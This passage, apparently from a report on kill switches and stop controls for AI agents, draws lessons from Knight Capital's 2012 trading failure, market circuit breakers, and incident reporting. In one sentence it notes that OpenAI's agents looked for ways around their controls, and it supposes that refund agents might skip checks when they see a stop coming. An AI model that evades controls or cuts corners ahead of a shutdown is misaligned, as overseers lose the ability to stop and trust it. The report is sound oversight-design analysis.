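Kiteworks explains that its 30% figure refers to a formal, documented ability to terminate agents, which is different from automatic termination. That difference may explain the 21% figure, though the report calls both a "kill switch". Both figures appear to be shares of all respondents, only 64% of whom had AI in production. If only those organizations had kill switches, as many as 47% of them had one. Kiteworks also says the gap has widened since its earlier forecast, but it compares this survey with a different one of 225 people. The report's most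 relevant finding is that 23% of organizations with AI in production had never tested their ability to terminate an agent.

American Banker's headline is misleading because its 72% figure combines the bankers who chose kill switches as their weakest area with the 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators. A bank can also have a kill switch and still consider it its weakest area. Wondrasek notes that Writer's method is unverified. The surveys support the conclusion that regular testing is uncommon, but they don't establish what share of organizations could stop an agent.

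### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading is the closest large precedent, since many programs owned by different firms interact at high speed and with real money. Its best-documented failure happened at Knight Capital on August 1, 2012. The firm's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones, much as an orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents. A technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that, on the eighth server, still activated a trading function the firm had abandoned in 2003. A change in 2005 had disconnected that function from the counter that tracked when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since.

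The eighth server therefore kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. The router made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight Capital lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

The firm had warnings, monitoring and limits. From about 8:01 that morning, a system sent staff 97 e-mails identifying the error, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw on the firm's main risk monitor that large positions were building up. The monitor was not connected to the router, raised no alarms and did not display the limits staff were supposed to check the positions against. The account holding these positions had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. If the positions grew evenly to their final total of about $6.65 billion, they passed the limit in around one second.

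Knight Capital also had no procedure for such an incident. Its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, was already in force and was meant to prevent this. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. The rule doesn't require a separate kill switch, though a limit that blocks all further orders can do much the same job. The European Union's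 rules for algorithmic trading do require a kill switch, which must be able to cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once.

Knight Capital had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. In the initial review, the firm mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router failed. The chief executive then signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, confirmed only that the firm had "processes" for complying. This was the first case the SEC brought under the rule. A refund shop could repeat the mistake in Knight's review by testing its $100 limit every month without asking what happens if the gateway sends each refund 1,000 times.

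### What happens when a whole market stops

Exchanges can stop everyone's trading at once. In the United States, a 7% or 13% fall in the main share index halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Four halts took place between March 9 and 18, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy (2020).

Critics worry that traders who see a trading halt coming will rush to sell before it starts, which could push prices down to the level that triggers it. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam proposed this "magnet effect" in 1994, and the evidence for it is mixed. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports signs of the effect in China, where offers to sell grew larger the longer a stock had been hard to trade. This evidence is indirect, because offers to sell would also build up in an ordinary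 panic.

*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study from the World Federation of Exchanges, found the opposite in the March 2020 halts. Traders tended to hold back just before trading stopped, and prices were steadier afterwards. The federation represents the exchanges that operate the halts, so it has an interest in the result. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found mixed effects in the same four halts. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but trading volume rose and buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen hardest. It also found that exchanges reopened at significantly different times. Four halts are a small sample, and all of them occurred over eight trading days in one unusual crisis.

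*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used a simulated market to compare trading halts with price limits, which reject trades outside a set range but let other trading continue. With the same settings, the two prevented falls about equally well. Halts worked better only when mistaken orders caused the fall and the halt applied to individual stocks. The study also cites earlier work in which an index-wide halt made sellers rush and the fall sharper.

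Refund workers have less reason than traders to rush because they have no money of their own at stake. But customers' personal agents might file thousands of claims if they learned that the refund desk was about to close. A worker might also skip checks to finish its queue if it could see that a stop was near. Nobody appears to have measured this in language-model agents, but the shop could do so in a drill by showing only some workers how close the alarm count is to the limit. Until it has a result, it should hide the count from all workers.

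### Which trading lessons apply to agents

The most useful lesson for agents is to compare what leaves a system with what entered it. The SEC found that Knight Capital had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. The refund shop can use a few lines of ordinary software to compare the number of refunds with the number of customers' claims, whatever its agents are doing. The Knight Capital case also supports connecting each monitor to something that can block an action, having a second person check every software change, and stopping a system before trying to repair it.

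Other parts of the precedent apply less well to agents. A trade consists of a stock, a price and a quantity, so a program can detect an absurd one. Agents also write messages, edit files and run code, and no simple limit covers all of these. OpenAI's agents looked for a way around their controls, which Knight Capital's router did not do. Exchanges can halt a market because all trades pass through a few regulated companies, but agents' dealings in the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe do not.

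Knight Capital's failure was also unusually easy to see. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US bank regulator FDIC, told American Banker that he worried more about a model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months. If the refund workers overpaid every customer by $1, the shop would lose $100,000 a day, or $3 million in 30 days, and no single refund would look suspicious. A drill modeled on Knight Capital would not test for this, so the shop could also plant small, repeated errors and measure how many days pass before anyone notices.

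Meghji also recommends slowing a faulty system, restricting what it can do and bringing in people before shutting it down completely. Each of these steps needs its own drill.

### Why incident records mislead

Incidents that an operator stops quickly rarely become public. Suppose agents develop 1,000 serious faults and operators stop 950 of them in time. If 1% of the stopped faults and 60% of the other 50 become public, the public record will contain about 10 successful stops and 30 failures. The controls would appear to fail in three cases out of four, even though they worked 95% of the time.

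The earlier finding that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of 1,213 reported incidents is therefore compatible both with controls that usually work and with controls that usually fail. Nobody can tell which is true without knowing how many incidents went unreported.

Surveys suggest the number is large. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a poll of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, which sells communications software. In the poll, 74% of businesses had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. If each respondent spoke for a different business, that is about 1,870 businesses, more than the 1,213 incidents in the analysis, which cover AI harm of every kind. Many of the withdrawals were probably planned over days and were not emergency stops.

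The rate was even higher, at 81%, among businesses with the most developed oversight, perhaps because they run more agents or are better at noticing problems. Either way, counting stops as failures would make the more careful businesses look worse.

Other polls report even higher figures, and their sponsors also have products to sell. *Kore.ai survey says firms face unmanaged AI agent risk* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 79% of more than 400 US business technology leaders had reversed an agent's action. Kore.ai sells agent software. In *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), an Economist Enterprise study supported by the data-recovery company Rubrik, 98% of organizations had experienced a "disruptive" incident involving an agent. With a share that high, "disruptive" probably covers minor annoyances as well as serious harm.

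Data breaches show how much can stay hidden even where disclosure laws apply. Kiteworks cites a count of 136 confirmed breaches through suppliers in 2025, which affected about 26,000 organizations beyond those publicly named. The median delay before disclosure was 73 days. Those breaches were not specific to AI, but operators of AI agents have at least as much reason to keep quiet. Developers rarely publish the results of their internal safety tests either. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found none for 25 of its 30 agents.

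Published drills can mislead in the opposite direction, because a company may repeat a drill until it succeeds and report only the last attempt. A useful record therefore includes every attempt, along with the fault, the version of the system, the five measures and whether the stop was necessary. If the shop stops agents 40 times in a year and two of those stops fail, its failure rate is 5%, a figure it could not get from an incident database.
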